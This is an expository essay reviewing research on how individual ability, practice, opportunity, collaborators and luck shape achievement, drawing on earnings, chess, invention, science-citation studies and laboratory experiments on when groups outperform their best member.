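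Higher ability could still raise a man's chances of becoming a top earner, even though average ability plateaus among top earners. Suppose 5% of men of average ability earn more than €60,000, compared with 20% of men two standard deviations above average, and that luck alone decides how much more they earn. Average ability would then be the same at every wage above €60,000, as it was in Sweden, but the higher-ability men would still be four times as likely as the average men to reach the top 1%. The Swedish result suggests that something other than test scores separates very high earners from high earners, but it doesn't show whether another ten IQ points would help someone become either.

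Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, soon repeated the Swedish analysis using Finnish military test scores and tax-year earnings at the same ages, 35 to 45. He had test scores for 476,000 men born between 1962 and 1979, but most of his analysis uses those born by 1974. The Finnish and Swedish graphs look very similar for the bottom 90% of earners. Above that, the Swedish line flattens while the Finnish line gets steeper.

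Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings had test scores that averaged around the 60th percentile. The average was about the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and the 80th for the top 1%. Terviö also calculated average earnings at each level of test scores, and found that they rose across the whole range, slightly faster near the top. This analysis is the more direct test of whether extra ability still pays, and it shows no threshold.

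To hide the highest Finnish wages, Statistics Finland replaces every wage in the top 1% with the median for that group. Terviö therefore cannot compare wages within the top 1%, where luck might matter most. But the Swedish plateau begins around the 90th percentile, well below that range.

Terviö calls the disagreement a mystery and offers some possible reasons. Sweden and Finland may distinguish earnings from investment income differently, which matters most for the rich, since business owners can often take their income as capital gains. However, leaving out business income made little difference to the Finnish results. The Swedish test also had four parts while the Finnish one had three, and the two studies covered somewhat different birth years.

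Motivation could also have played a part. Swedish men took the test before their military service began, and some never served, while Finnish men took it as conscripts. If future high earners in Sweden were unusually likely to put little effort into the test, their scores would understate their ability. But this would have to apply to the top tenth of earners and hardly at all to those just below, which makes the explanation less plausible. The two economies might really differ, but Terviö cannot think of a mechanism.

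His paper is a short first draft, but it covers several times as many men as the Swedish study. Given both studies, it is hard to treat the Swedish plateau as a general fact about ability and income. The University of Amsterdam (2023) also notes that the Swedish findings cover only cognitive ability and only men in one country. In Finland, scores for personality traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation were related to earnings in much the same way as cognitive scores.

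Wages are an indirect measure of how well people do difficult work. Terviö cites a 2023 study of Finnish inventors by Aghion, Akcigit, Hyytinen and Toivanen, which combined the military tests with patent records. The share of men who were inventors rose steadily with ability, from under 1% below the median to about 7% among those with the highest score on the visual reasoning test. These men were ordinary conscripts, so special schooling for gifted children is less likely to explain the pattern than in the American study.

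### Ability and practice in chess

Chess is useful for separating ability from practice because players' results are public and the skill takes years to learn. The Elo rating system scores players by their results and the strength of their opponents. ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* puts beginners at about 1,000 points, average club players at 1,600, experts above 2,000 and grandmasters at 2,500 or more. In 2019 the best player, Magnus Carlsen, had about 2,850.

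*Does Far Transfer Exist?* summarises two meta-analyses that link chess to general cognitive ability. Chess players scored half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. Among players, the stronger ones did better on tests of solving new problems, mental speed, short-term memory and acquired knowledge, which would not be the case if practice were all that mattered. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* credits this second result to Burgoyne and colleagues. PsyPost's *Study links chess skill with numerical, visuospatial and verbal intelligence* (2016) describes their 2016 work as some of the most conclusive evidence that intelligence matters for skilled performance.

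The correlation between intelligence and chess skill probably arises because intelligent people are more likely to take up chess and to become good at it. Playing chess could also make people more intelligent, but experiments on whether training in one skill improves others, including studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren, have mostly found little support for this.

Vaci, Edelsbrunner, Stern and colleagues (2019) tracked 90 Austrian chess players through their careers in *The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development*. More intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice and reached a higher peak. Practice therefore did not make intelligence irrelevant, as Ericsson's followers might argue it does after the early stages. However, a sample of 90 players from one country cannot show whether this holds among the world's best.

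### Child stars and adult champions

A review in *Science*, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, appears to show that early promise is a disadvantage among top performers. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 data sets on 34,839 leading adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, composers and chess players, and found that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. Only 18% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors did so as adults, and 72% of international adult athletes had not competed at that level as juniors. In chess, the world's top ten players under 14 and the top ten adults were nearly 90% different people.

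These figures are compatible with a huge advantage for early stars. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 young athletes, 1,000 reach international junior competitions. Later, 180 of those 1,000 reach international adult competitions, along with 463 of the other 99,000. This means 72% of the adult competitors were not junior stars, even though 18% of the junior stars succeeded, compared with about 0.5% of everybody else. Güllich and his co-authors report a similar gap, with an odds ratio of 49 in favour of the junior stars.

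They also report that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. This does not show that childhood ability is useless, because the measure changes little even when ability gives a large advantage. They calculate the overlap by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in either. The top 5% contains five times as many people as the top 1%, so the groups would be 80% different even if every gifted child became a top earner. If gifted children were five times as likely as other people to become top earners, the groups would still be about 96% different.

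The harder claim to explain is that, among the very best adults, the most successful had been worse than the rest when young. Nobel laureates' early work had less impact than that of nominees who never won. Over a decade, the adult chess players who ranked in the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but their ratings at 14 had been 62 points lower. The chess comparison involves only 24 players, so if ratings at 14 typically varied by about 100 points, chance could easily produce a 62-point gap.

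Güllich and his co-authors argue that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones) could explain the pattern, because neither would turn a positive relationship negative. They are right about those two, but selection can turn it negative. The geneticist Michel Nivard made this objection, and *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post by Punditokraterne, quotes him as calling the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection".

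Whether selection reverses the slope depends on how people get into the sample. If researchers chose people purely for their adult performance, and the underlying relationship were linear, selection would weaken the correlation but leave it positive. The correlation can become negative if early success also helps people get in. For example, a scientist with a brilliant start may be nominated for a Nobel Prize partly on reputation, while one with a slow start needs outstanding later work to be noticed. Among nominees, the slow starters would then tend to have the better later work.

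*Studying the Best Can Mislead* examines the same problem using simulations and records of chess players and athletes. It found that selection alone could make helpful traits look useless or harmful among the elite, and that the result depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined "elite". Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, accepts that early and adult stars are mostly different people but warns against concluding that early success hurts.

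The same doubt applies to the review's findings on practice. World-class athletes had spent less time practising their main sport than athletes who were only among the best in their country, and more time on other sports, typically two over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had broader interests than winners of national science awards. Güllich and his co-authors suggest that trying several fields helps people find one that suits them, makes them better learners and protects them from burnout. These ideas are plausible and count against the view that the person who practises most will win. But many of the champions had practised a great deal and had been better than most of their peers from early on.

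## What teachers, colleagues and luck add to individual achievement

Two people of equal ability who practise equally hard can still differ widely in what they achieve if only one of them grows up near a good university, works with a brilliant colleague or gets an early break. People often confuse three claims about such differences: that surroundings determine who gets to develop a talent, that surroundings raise the output of people who have already developed theirs, and that chance determines who gets the recognition. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be true while the other two were false.

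### Who gets to develop a talent

To test whether opportunity matters, researchers need to compare people of equal ability in unequal surroundings. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) does this using the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. The paper covers all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and counts their later doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics.

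At the same Olympiad score, competitors from low-income countries produced about 29% fewer publications than those from high-income countries and received about 43% fewer citations. (Reading the coefficients from the logarithmic regressions directly as percentages gives 34% and 56%.) Agarwal and Gaule also estimated what each extra Olympiad point was worth, so the disadvantage can be expressed in points.

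| Outcome in mathematics | Each extra Olympiad point | Low-income country, same score | Disadvantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | +1 percentage point | −16 percentage points | 16 |
| Publications | +2.6% | −34% | 13 |
| Citations | +4.3% | −56% | 13 |

The standard deviation of the scores was 11 points, so coming from a poor country was a bigger disadvantage than scoring one standard deviation lower as a teenager. But talent still mattered a great deal, even in this select group. Gold medallists who earned a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as people with doctorates from the top ten departments. Only about ten of the competitors ever won one, so the ratio is imprecise.

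Agarwal and Gaule cannot say why the gap exists. Two obvious possible reasons are worse universities at home and the need to earn money sooner. Competitors from poor countries may also have trained harder for the Olympiad, so that the same score reflects less ability, or they may have seen the Olympiad mainly as a way into a good university. But the gap leaves out everyone who never reached the Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the competitors and 64% of the gold medallists.

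Similar gaps exist within a single rich country. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked the patent records of 1.2 million inventors to tax returns. Children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. The researchers also had test scores for 2.5 million children who had attended New York City's public schools. Maths scores in third grade, at about age eight, predicted who would later patent but accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Eighth-grade scores accounted for half.

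Opportunity Insights' research summary, *Finding America's "Lost Einsteins"*, reports that poor children who scored in the top 5% in third-grade maths were no more likely to become inventors than rich children who scored below average. NBER's *Nature Versus Nurture* reports an estimate that ability at birth explains only 5.7% of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor children. That figure is an extrapolation, because the earliest test scores come from third grade.

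Test scores may miss whatever makes someone inventive, so the gap could still reflect ability. Bell and colleagues therefore looked at what people invented. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, where many medical device makers are based, were especially likely to patent medical devices. The pattern held across 445 narrow classes of technology. A child whose parents held a patent in amplifiers was much more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas. Girls tended to patent in the same fields as the women inventors around them, and boys in the same fields as the men. Genes might make someone inventive, but they are unlikely to explain why a girl's field matches that of local women inventors rather than men.

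The researchers estimated from these patterns that moving a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin would raise the chance of becoming an inventor by 17% to 50%. They could not tell whether the cause was knowledge, ambition or contacts. Some of the family effect might come from parents bringing their children into the business.

In their model, a child who is never exposed to invention never becomes an inventor, however able. Suppose 80% of rich children and 8% of poor children are exposed to it, and that among those exposed, 1% of children with average maths scores and 5% of top scorers become inventors. Then 0.8% of average-scoring rich children become inventors, but only 0.4% of top-scoring poor children do. Talent multiplies the chances of rich and poor children alike by five, but someone comparing only those two figures might conclude that it matters little.

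Women and poorer people who become inventors have patents that are cited about as often as everyone else's. If obstacles discouraged only mediocre inventors, the patents of those who got through should be cited more often, so the similar citation rates suggest that the missing inventors include some who would have been outstanding. The rates could also be similar because obstacles continue to hold people back after they become inventors.

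Byington and Felps (2010) argue in *Why do IQ scores predict job performance?* that institutions partly create the link between ability and success. Schools put high scorers in classes with better teachers and fewer disruptions. Colleges admit students on the SAT, and employers recruit from selective colleges and then pick "high-potential" staff for extra training. Each advantage makes the next easier to get, a process that sociologists call cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect. In one sample that Byington and Felps cite, children with an IQ of 120 in first grade tended to reach 135 by fifth grade, while those at 80 slipped to 74. Regression to the mean alone would have moved both groups towards 100.

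Industrial psychologists usually explain the link between intelligence and job performance by saying that intelligent people learn their jobs faster. Studies find that job knowledge accounts for much of the link, but people could know more because they learned faster or because they were taught better, and both would produce the same correlation. If Byington and Felps are right, the link should be weaker where institutions rely less on tests. Their evidence for this is thin. A study of research staff in China found a correlation of −0.07 between IQ and job performance, but range restriction would shrink the correlation in such a group anyway.

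They would expect a weak to moderate link even without such institutions. Education level also cannot explain why, within the top 1%, higher scores predict more patents.

### What happens when a star disappears

Good scientists seek out other good scientists, so when productive researchers have productive colleagues, it is hard to tell who helped whom. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths. From a pool of 10,349 elite American life scientists, they picked the 112 who had died unexpectedly, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. They compared the co-authors these scientists left behind with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had lived.

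The co-authors' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The drop became clear only after three or four years, about the length of a typical research grant. It also affected papers that the star would have had no part in. The average star left 47 co-authors, so the combined loss equalled the entire output of two to four co-authors.

Co-authors lost more when the star's work was highly cited, and those whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost 12%. They lost no more when the star had sat on grant panels or controlled a lot of funding, or when the two had worked at the same institution. Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, rather than mainly a source of money and connections. They also acknowledge that one field may shrink after a star's death while another expands to take its place, so the loss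 to science as a whole could be smaller.

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied how scientists' work changed after a co-author died, using 63 deaths and 9,263 pairs of co-authors. They measured how similar each pair's expertise was from the journals they published in. The quality of the surviving co-authors' work fell significantly only among those closest to the dead scientist's field. The number of papers fell more among the closest and the most distant co-authors than among those in between. Close co-authors seem to supply ideas, and distant ones skills that are hard to replace. The finding about distant co-authors is less certain because one of the methods, applied to that group alone, showed a rise instead of a fall.

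An earlier and far larger shock came in 1933, when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect academics. Within two years, German universities lost 18% of their mathematicians and about 13% of their physicists and chemists. The economist Fabian Waldinger could compare departments that lost more than half their staff with departments that lost nobody.

The quality of a mathematics department's professors had a large effect on its doctoral students. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in that quality lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and of ever becoming a full professor by 10. It also lowered the student's lifetime citations by about six, when the average was eleven. A famous supervisor's influence alone can help a student get a job, but the fall in citations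 suggests that the students' research suffered too.

By contrast, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found that established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany did not become measurably less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones. One explanation is that these scientists had already finished their training and could exchange ideas by letter with people elsewhere. An earlier draft, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008), reports that losing a co-author of average quality did cut a scientist's output, by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. In both the German and American results, collaborators matter to a scientist, but colleagues who only work nearby hardly do.

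Departments as a whole did suffer, because they lost the research of the people dismissed and good replacements were scarce. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists caused a lasting drop of 0.2 standard deviations in a department's output, while losing 10% of its facilities caused a temporary drop of only 0.05. Dismissing star scientists did by far the most harm, which is evidence against the idea that one competent scientist is as good as another.

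### Taking a talent to a new employer

Another way to separate people's own contribution from that of their surroundings is to track their performance when they move. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) followed 1,052 star analysts at Wall Street investment banks between 1988 and 1996. *Institutional Investor* magazine had ranked the analysts by polling clients who used their research. Those who changed banks did worse immediately, and the effect lasted at least five years.

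The fall was steepest among analysts who went to weaker banks or moved alone, and lasted only two years among those who moved between equally strong banks. Those who joined a stronger bank or brought their team with them showed no significant decline. Part of what looked like personal brilliance had therefore depended on colleagues and the bank's resources. Analysts choose when to leave, though, and some may have left because they expected trouble. The rankings also measure both the quality of the analysis and reputation among clients, which a bank's sales staff can influence.

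Surgeons provide a cleaner test because some operate at several hospitals during the same period. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Huckman and Pisano studied heart bypass operations by about 200 surgeons in Pennsylvania. The more operations a surgeon had recently done at a hospital, the better that surgeon's patients there fared, after adjusting for how ill they were. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Differences in ability between surgeons cannot explain this, because the study compares the same surgeon's results at different hospitals. The likely reason is the surgeon's familiarity with a particular hospital's nurses, anaesthetists and routines.

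Neither study shows that ability is unimportant. Huckman and Pisano's comparison holds the surgeon's ability constant, so it cannot measure how much better one surgeon is than another. The analysts who moved were all stars already.

### How chance makes a hit

Luck is hard to study because history happens only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem by running the same music market several times. Their 14,341 participants visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, and their choices served as a measure of quality. The rest were split into eight separate groups and could also see how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song.

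Seeing other people's choices made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Watts later gave the example of the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

A simple model shows how copying can make one of two equally good songs far more popular than the other. Each song starts with one download, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. In the long run, a song's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0% and 100%, so half the time one song gets more than three-quarters of the downloads. If listeners ignored each other and chose at random, both songs would finish near 50%.

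Quality still mattered in the experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, while luck mattered most for the songs in between. In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts (2008) deceived visitors by inverting the popularity ranking. Many songs then rose or fell in line with the false ranking, but the very best gradually recovered.

How far this applies outside music depends on how easily people can judge quality for themselves. Early popularity can't make a weak chess player champion, because the title is decided by winning games. Scientific citations are closer to song downloads, because researchers tend to read and cite what others have already cited, and famous scientists often get more credit than unknown ones for the same idea. This could be one reason the Olympiad competitors from poor countries fell further behind in citations than in publications. It also means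 that citation counts partly reflect fame when studies use them to measure achievement.

### Why scientists work in teams

Scientists now do most of their research in groups. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors on a paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Two-author papers received 1.3 times as many citations as single-author papers in the 1950s, and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s.

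That advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each wrote an average solo paper would together collect twice the citations of one such paper, more than the team's 1.74 times. Citations are also spread so unevenly that the better of two solo papers would typically get about one and a half times the average. A pair could match much of the team advantage by working separately and keeping only the better paper. Laboratory studies address this issue with nominal groups, but citation counts alone cannot resolve it, since scientists choose which projects to do alone.

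Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that teams have become more common because, as knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need partners. Patent records fit this account. Over time, inventors have become older at their first patent, less likely to switch fields and more likely to work in teams. Si and Wang's finding that scientists publish less after losing a partner from a distant field also fits. On this view, even a very able person gains from collaborators, because nobody has time to learn everything a hard problem requires.

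Bigger teams may do a different kind of work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored each one by how later work cited it:

disruption = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. A paper with *a* = 45, *b* = 15 and *c* = 40 scores 0.30. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it built on that work. Small teams' papers scored higher on average, and the same scientist's papers tended to score lower when written with a larger team.

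Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that disruption scores fall automatically as papers cite more references, because a longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it. Large teams tend to cite more references, so the scoring method could explain some of the difference between large and small teams.

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, asked whose record best predicts how a team's work will do. They followed individuals through 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and estimated each person's usual citation impact from the work they did alone and with different partners. Teams generally did better than individuals, but the advantage shrank as the members became more unequal. The less-cited members predicted a team's impact better than the more-cited ones, and the result was typically close to the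 harmonic mean of the members' individual impacts. For two people with impacts *x* and *y*, that is

2*xy* / (*x* + *y*)

For a pair with impacts of 10 and 90, the ordinary average is 50 but the harmonic mean is only 18. Raising the stronger member from 90 to 100 barely changes the harmonic mean, while raising the weaker one from 10 to 20 brings it to about 33. If the weaker member stays at 10, the harmonic mean stays below 20 however strong the other becomes. An individual's ability can therefore have sharply diminishing returns in a team even if its returns don't diminish when that person works alone.

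However, citation impact is different from ability, and scientists do not choose their partners at random. A professor who publishes with a little-cited student may be working on a modest training project that would have attracted few citations with any co-author. Some of the less-cited partner's apparent negative effect may therefore come from the choice of project.

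## When a group beats its average member and when it beats its best

Unlike citation records, laboratory experiments can show whether a group did better than its best member would have done alone. Researchers assign people to groups and choose the tasks, so they can compare each group with a nominal group, meaning the same number of people working alone. A group has a weak advantage if it outperforms a randomly chosen member of the nominal group, and a strong advantage if it outperforms the best one. Weak advantages are very common, while strong ones are much rarer and depend heavily on the task.

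### How tasks combine people's efforts

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' efforts combine. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes his main types. In an additive task, such as pulling a weight, the group's result is the sum of what the members do. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a puzzle, the group has to settle on one proposal, so one good proposal is enough. In a conjunctive task, everyone has to succeed. Climbers roped together reach the summit only if all of them get past an overhang, and they climb no faster than the slowest member.

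The type of task determines a group's potential, which is what the group would achieve if it combined its members' efforts perfectly. In an additive task, doubling the number of equally good members doubles the potential. In a disjunctive task, the potential is the best member's performance, which rises more and more slowly as the group grows. In a conjunctive task, the potential is the weakest member's performance, which falls as the group grows.

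In groups of three people drawn at random from the population, the highest IQ averages about 113 and the lowest about 87. In groups of six, the averages are about 119 and 81, and in groups of 100 they are about 138 and 62. A large random group is therefore well suited to a puzzle that only one member needs to solve, but badly suited to a conjunctive task, which one weak member can ruin. Dividing up the work can help with conjunctive tasks. On a climb, for example, the best climbers can go first, fix ropes and help the others over an overhang.

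Real groups often fall short of their potential. The psychologists Hackman and Morris expressed this as a formula in 1975:

actual performance = potential − process losses + process gains

If four people can each pull 100 kg alone but only 340 kg together, the group has a net process loss of 60 kg. Ringelmann found this kind of loss in 1913: the bigger the group, the less weight each person pulled. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck attribute most of this loss to poor coordination, meaning that people do not all pull hardest at the same moment.

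Other losses come from reduced motivation. People put in less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their contribution hardly seems to matter, or when they don't want to be exploited by others they suspect of slacking. All three problems tend to get worse in larger groups.

Brainstorming is the best-known example of process loss in mental work. In 1957 Alex Osborn claimed that people would come up with far more ideas, and better ones, in a group than alone. In experiments, groups have hardly ever produced as many ideas as the same number of people working separately, even after the researchers removed duplicates from the separate lists. The groups' ideas were no better on average either. Diehl and Stroebe found in 1987 that the main cause was having to wait while someone else talked.

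### Five people against one expert

Suppose five people each independently have a 0.3 chance of solving a problem, while an expert has a 0.8 chance. Whether the five do better than the expert depends on how many of them have to solve it for the group to succeed.

| Who has to solve the problem | Five people | 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 0.83 | over 0.99 |
| At least two | 0.47 | over 0.99 |
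| A majority | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Everyone | 0.002 | almost 0 |

For five people who each have an independent 0.3 chance of success, Lorge and Solomon's formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.83, that at least one succeeds. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3^5, or 0.002. The chance that a majority succeeds is 0.16, the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five people succeed (0.132, 0.028 and 0.002).

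The five people are slightly more likely to succeed than the expert if only one of them has to succeed, and nearly certain to fail if all of them must. If a majority must be right, the group does worse than any one member would alone, and adding more people of the same ability lowers its chances further.

When people answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant is guilty, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member if all are equally accurate, each is right more than half the time, and they make their mistakes independently. *Collective Wisdom*, a paper on how groups combine judgements, notes that the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as a jury grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and 85% of the time in a group of 25. The larger group would therefore do better than an expert who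 is right 80% of the time.

In practice, group members often don't succeed or fail independently. If five people all learned the same method, and it works on three problems in ten, they will either all solve a given problem or all fail. The group then has a 0.3 chance of solving it, the same as one member alone.

If a problem is beyond all five people, each person's chance of solving it is zero, and the chance that anyone succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0)^*k* = 0 for any number of people, *k*. Five people who can't read Chinese won't translate a Chinese poem by each trying it. To succeed, a group needs at least one sufficiently able member, however many less able members it has.

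A very small chance of solving a problem is quite different from no chance, because it adds up across a large group. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance, five people have about a 0.5% chance, but 1,000 people have a 63% chance. So anyone relying on a group's size needs to know whether the problem is very hard for its members or impossible for them. Given time, the members may also learn something that makes an impossible problem solvable.

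Groups have a further advantage when a problem has separate stages, as in Lorge and Solomon's second model. Suppose there are two stages, and each person has an independent 0.3 chance of solving each. One person then has a 0.09 chance of solving both. If five people work separately, there is a 0.38 chance that at least one of them solves both. If they share each solution as they find it, the group has a 0.83 chance of solving each stage and a 0.69 chance of solving both. The group still fails if nobody can solve one of the stages.

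### Recognising the right answer

The 0.83 in the example is correct only if the group adopts the right answer whenever a member finds it. In 1954, Torrance tested this with US Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Pilots had the highest status and gunners the lowest. About one crew in ten failed to choose the right answer when the pilot had found it before the discussion, compared with a third when the gunner had.

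Either failure rate would put the five people behind the expert. If they adopt an available right answer nine times in ten, their chance of success falls from 0.83 to 0.75, and if they do so two times in three, it falls to 0.55. To match the expert's 0.8, they would have to adopt the right answer 96% of the time.

Groups are much better at adopting a member's correct answer when the task is demonstrable, meaning that the member can show the others the answer is right. For example, someone who has unscrambled an anagram only has to say the word. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". It is harder to prove that a candidate is the best one for a job, so members may fall back on status, confidence or the number of people on each side.

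Even when a question has a right answer, a group often needs more than one correct member to reach it. *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, gives the usual rule as "truth-supported wins", meaning that a group accepts a right answer if at least two members arrive at it. The exception is problems whose answer is obvious once somebody says it. In the five-person example, needing two correct members instead of one cuts the chance of success from 0.83 to 0.47. Matching the expert would then take nine such people instead of five.

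If a group needs two correct members, it should do about as well as its second-best member. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) found this pattern in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, where they asked people to work out hidden rules. Groups of four found correct hypotheses only as well as the second-best of four people working alone. They were better at rejecting errors, matching the best individual at avoiding implausible hypotheses.

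A group can also get an answer wrong when most of its members start out right. Collins's *Group deliberation* describes a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which people answered questions alone and then discussed them in groups. When most members had been right at first, the group's answer was right only 79% of the time.

Part of the difficulty is that group members want other things besides the right answer. Nate Meikle, a business professor whose research appears in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), notes that an employee may care more about pleasing the boss than about being right. He argues that groups make better decisions when members improve at proving their own proposals correct and at recognising correct proposals from others.

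"Truth wins" can bring a group up to the level of its best member, but not above it. To do better, members have to combine partial solutions or catch one another's mistakes. The letters-to-numbers problems that Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues used in 2006 gave people many chances to do both.

In these problems, each of ten letters stands for a different digit from 0 to 9. On each trial, people propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. They guess what one letter stands for, and the experimenter says whether they are right. If A + B comes to DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits can't add up to more than 17. A cleverer approach is to ask for the sum of all ten letters. It is always 45, so the answer shows at once which letters stand for 4 and 5. Someone who thinks of this can explain it to the others in seconds.

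Jarrett (2006), in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*, reports on a study of 760 students. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals working alone, and they asked more complex questions. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* concludes that three people are necessary and sufficient to beat the best individual on highly demonstrable problems of this sort.

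This counts as a strong advantage because the extra members did more than add their separate answers. However, groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The researchers also counted trials rather than hours of work, and a group that discusses each question at length can finish in fewer trials but still use far more labour than one person.

### When speed matters and when quality does

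Whether a group beats its average or best member can depend on how researchers measure success, even on a single task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues asked people to assign students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and the aim was to maximize the total value while obeying rules such as "C and F can't live in the same room". The researchers could make the task harder without changing anything else about it. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

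In the first phase, 1,200 people did five of these tasks alone. In the second, 828 of them did five more at different levels of difficulty, either alone or in groups of three that communicated by text chat. Everyone had up to ten minutes per task. The researchers compared the groups with nominal groups, which were sets of three people who worked alone. They used four benchmarks from the nominal groups: a random member, and the members with the highest score, the fastest time and the greatest efficiency (score divided by time taken) in the first phase.

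| Measure | Groups of three compared with individuals |
|---|---|
| Quality of the solution | Better than a random member, slightly worse than the highest scorer |
| Speed on the hardest tasks | Faster than a random member, about equal to the fastest |
| Efficiency on the hardest tasks | Better than even the most efficient |
| Efficiency on simple tasks | Worse than the members chosen for past performance |

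The groups' shortfall in quality was small, about 0.08 standard deviations, and barely statistically significant. But the benchmark was also fairly easy to beat. The researchers chose the highest scorer from past results, as a manager would have to, and those results were partly luck. If skill and luck contributed equally to scores, the highest scorer of three would average only 0.42 standard deviations above the mean on the next task, while whoever did best on that task would average 0.85 above it. Groups that cannot beat the previous highest scorer would have even more trouble beating the person who does best on the task itself.

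The computer recorded every move, so the researchers could see where the groups gained and lost time. Groups reached a first solution faster at every level of difficulty, and on the hardest tasks they also reached their best one sooner. They then lost time by trying further solutions that were no better and by taking longer to agree that they had finished. These delays were about the same on simple and hard tasks, while the time saved grew with difficulty, so cooperating was worthwhile only when the task was hard enough.

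Groups tried more solutions than the highest scorers, and a wider range of them, but did not find better ones. About 14% of the time, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest scorers. Almaatouq and his co-authors suggest saving the best solution automatically and letting a leader decide when to stop. They don't know why the wider search found nothing better, but they raise the possibility that the highest scorers understood the problem well enough to judge many arrangements in their heads and rule out bad ones.

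The efficiency result also depends on measuring elapsed time rather than total working time. A group of three that finishes in six minutes has used 18 minutes of people's time. This is worthwhile in an emergency when three people are available. A manager who pays by the hour and already knows who is best at the task would usually do better to give it to that person and find other work for the other two.

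A smaller study found the opposite effect of difficulty. Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, gave room assignment tasks to 85 people, mostly students, who worked alone or in online groups of three. Group members could see and hear one another instead of just typing. Working together improved scores on the easy tasks and reduced them on the hard ones. The researchers had predicted either that groups would do better on hard tasks and individuals on easy ones, as in some face-to-face studies, or that this pattern would disappear or reverse online, where cooperating may take extra mental effort. The results fit the second prediction.

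The evidence for this reversal is weak. The researchers had planned for 152 participants, and each group condition had only 21 people, in seven groups. Their hard tasks, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, were also much easier than the hardest ones in the earlier experiment. A later, much larger study, which used room assignment as one of 20 tasks, again found that the groups' advantage over a random member grew with difficulty.

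### Twenty tasks under the same conditions

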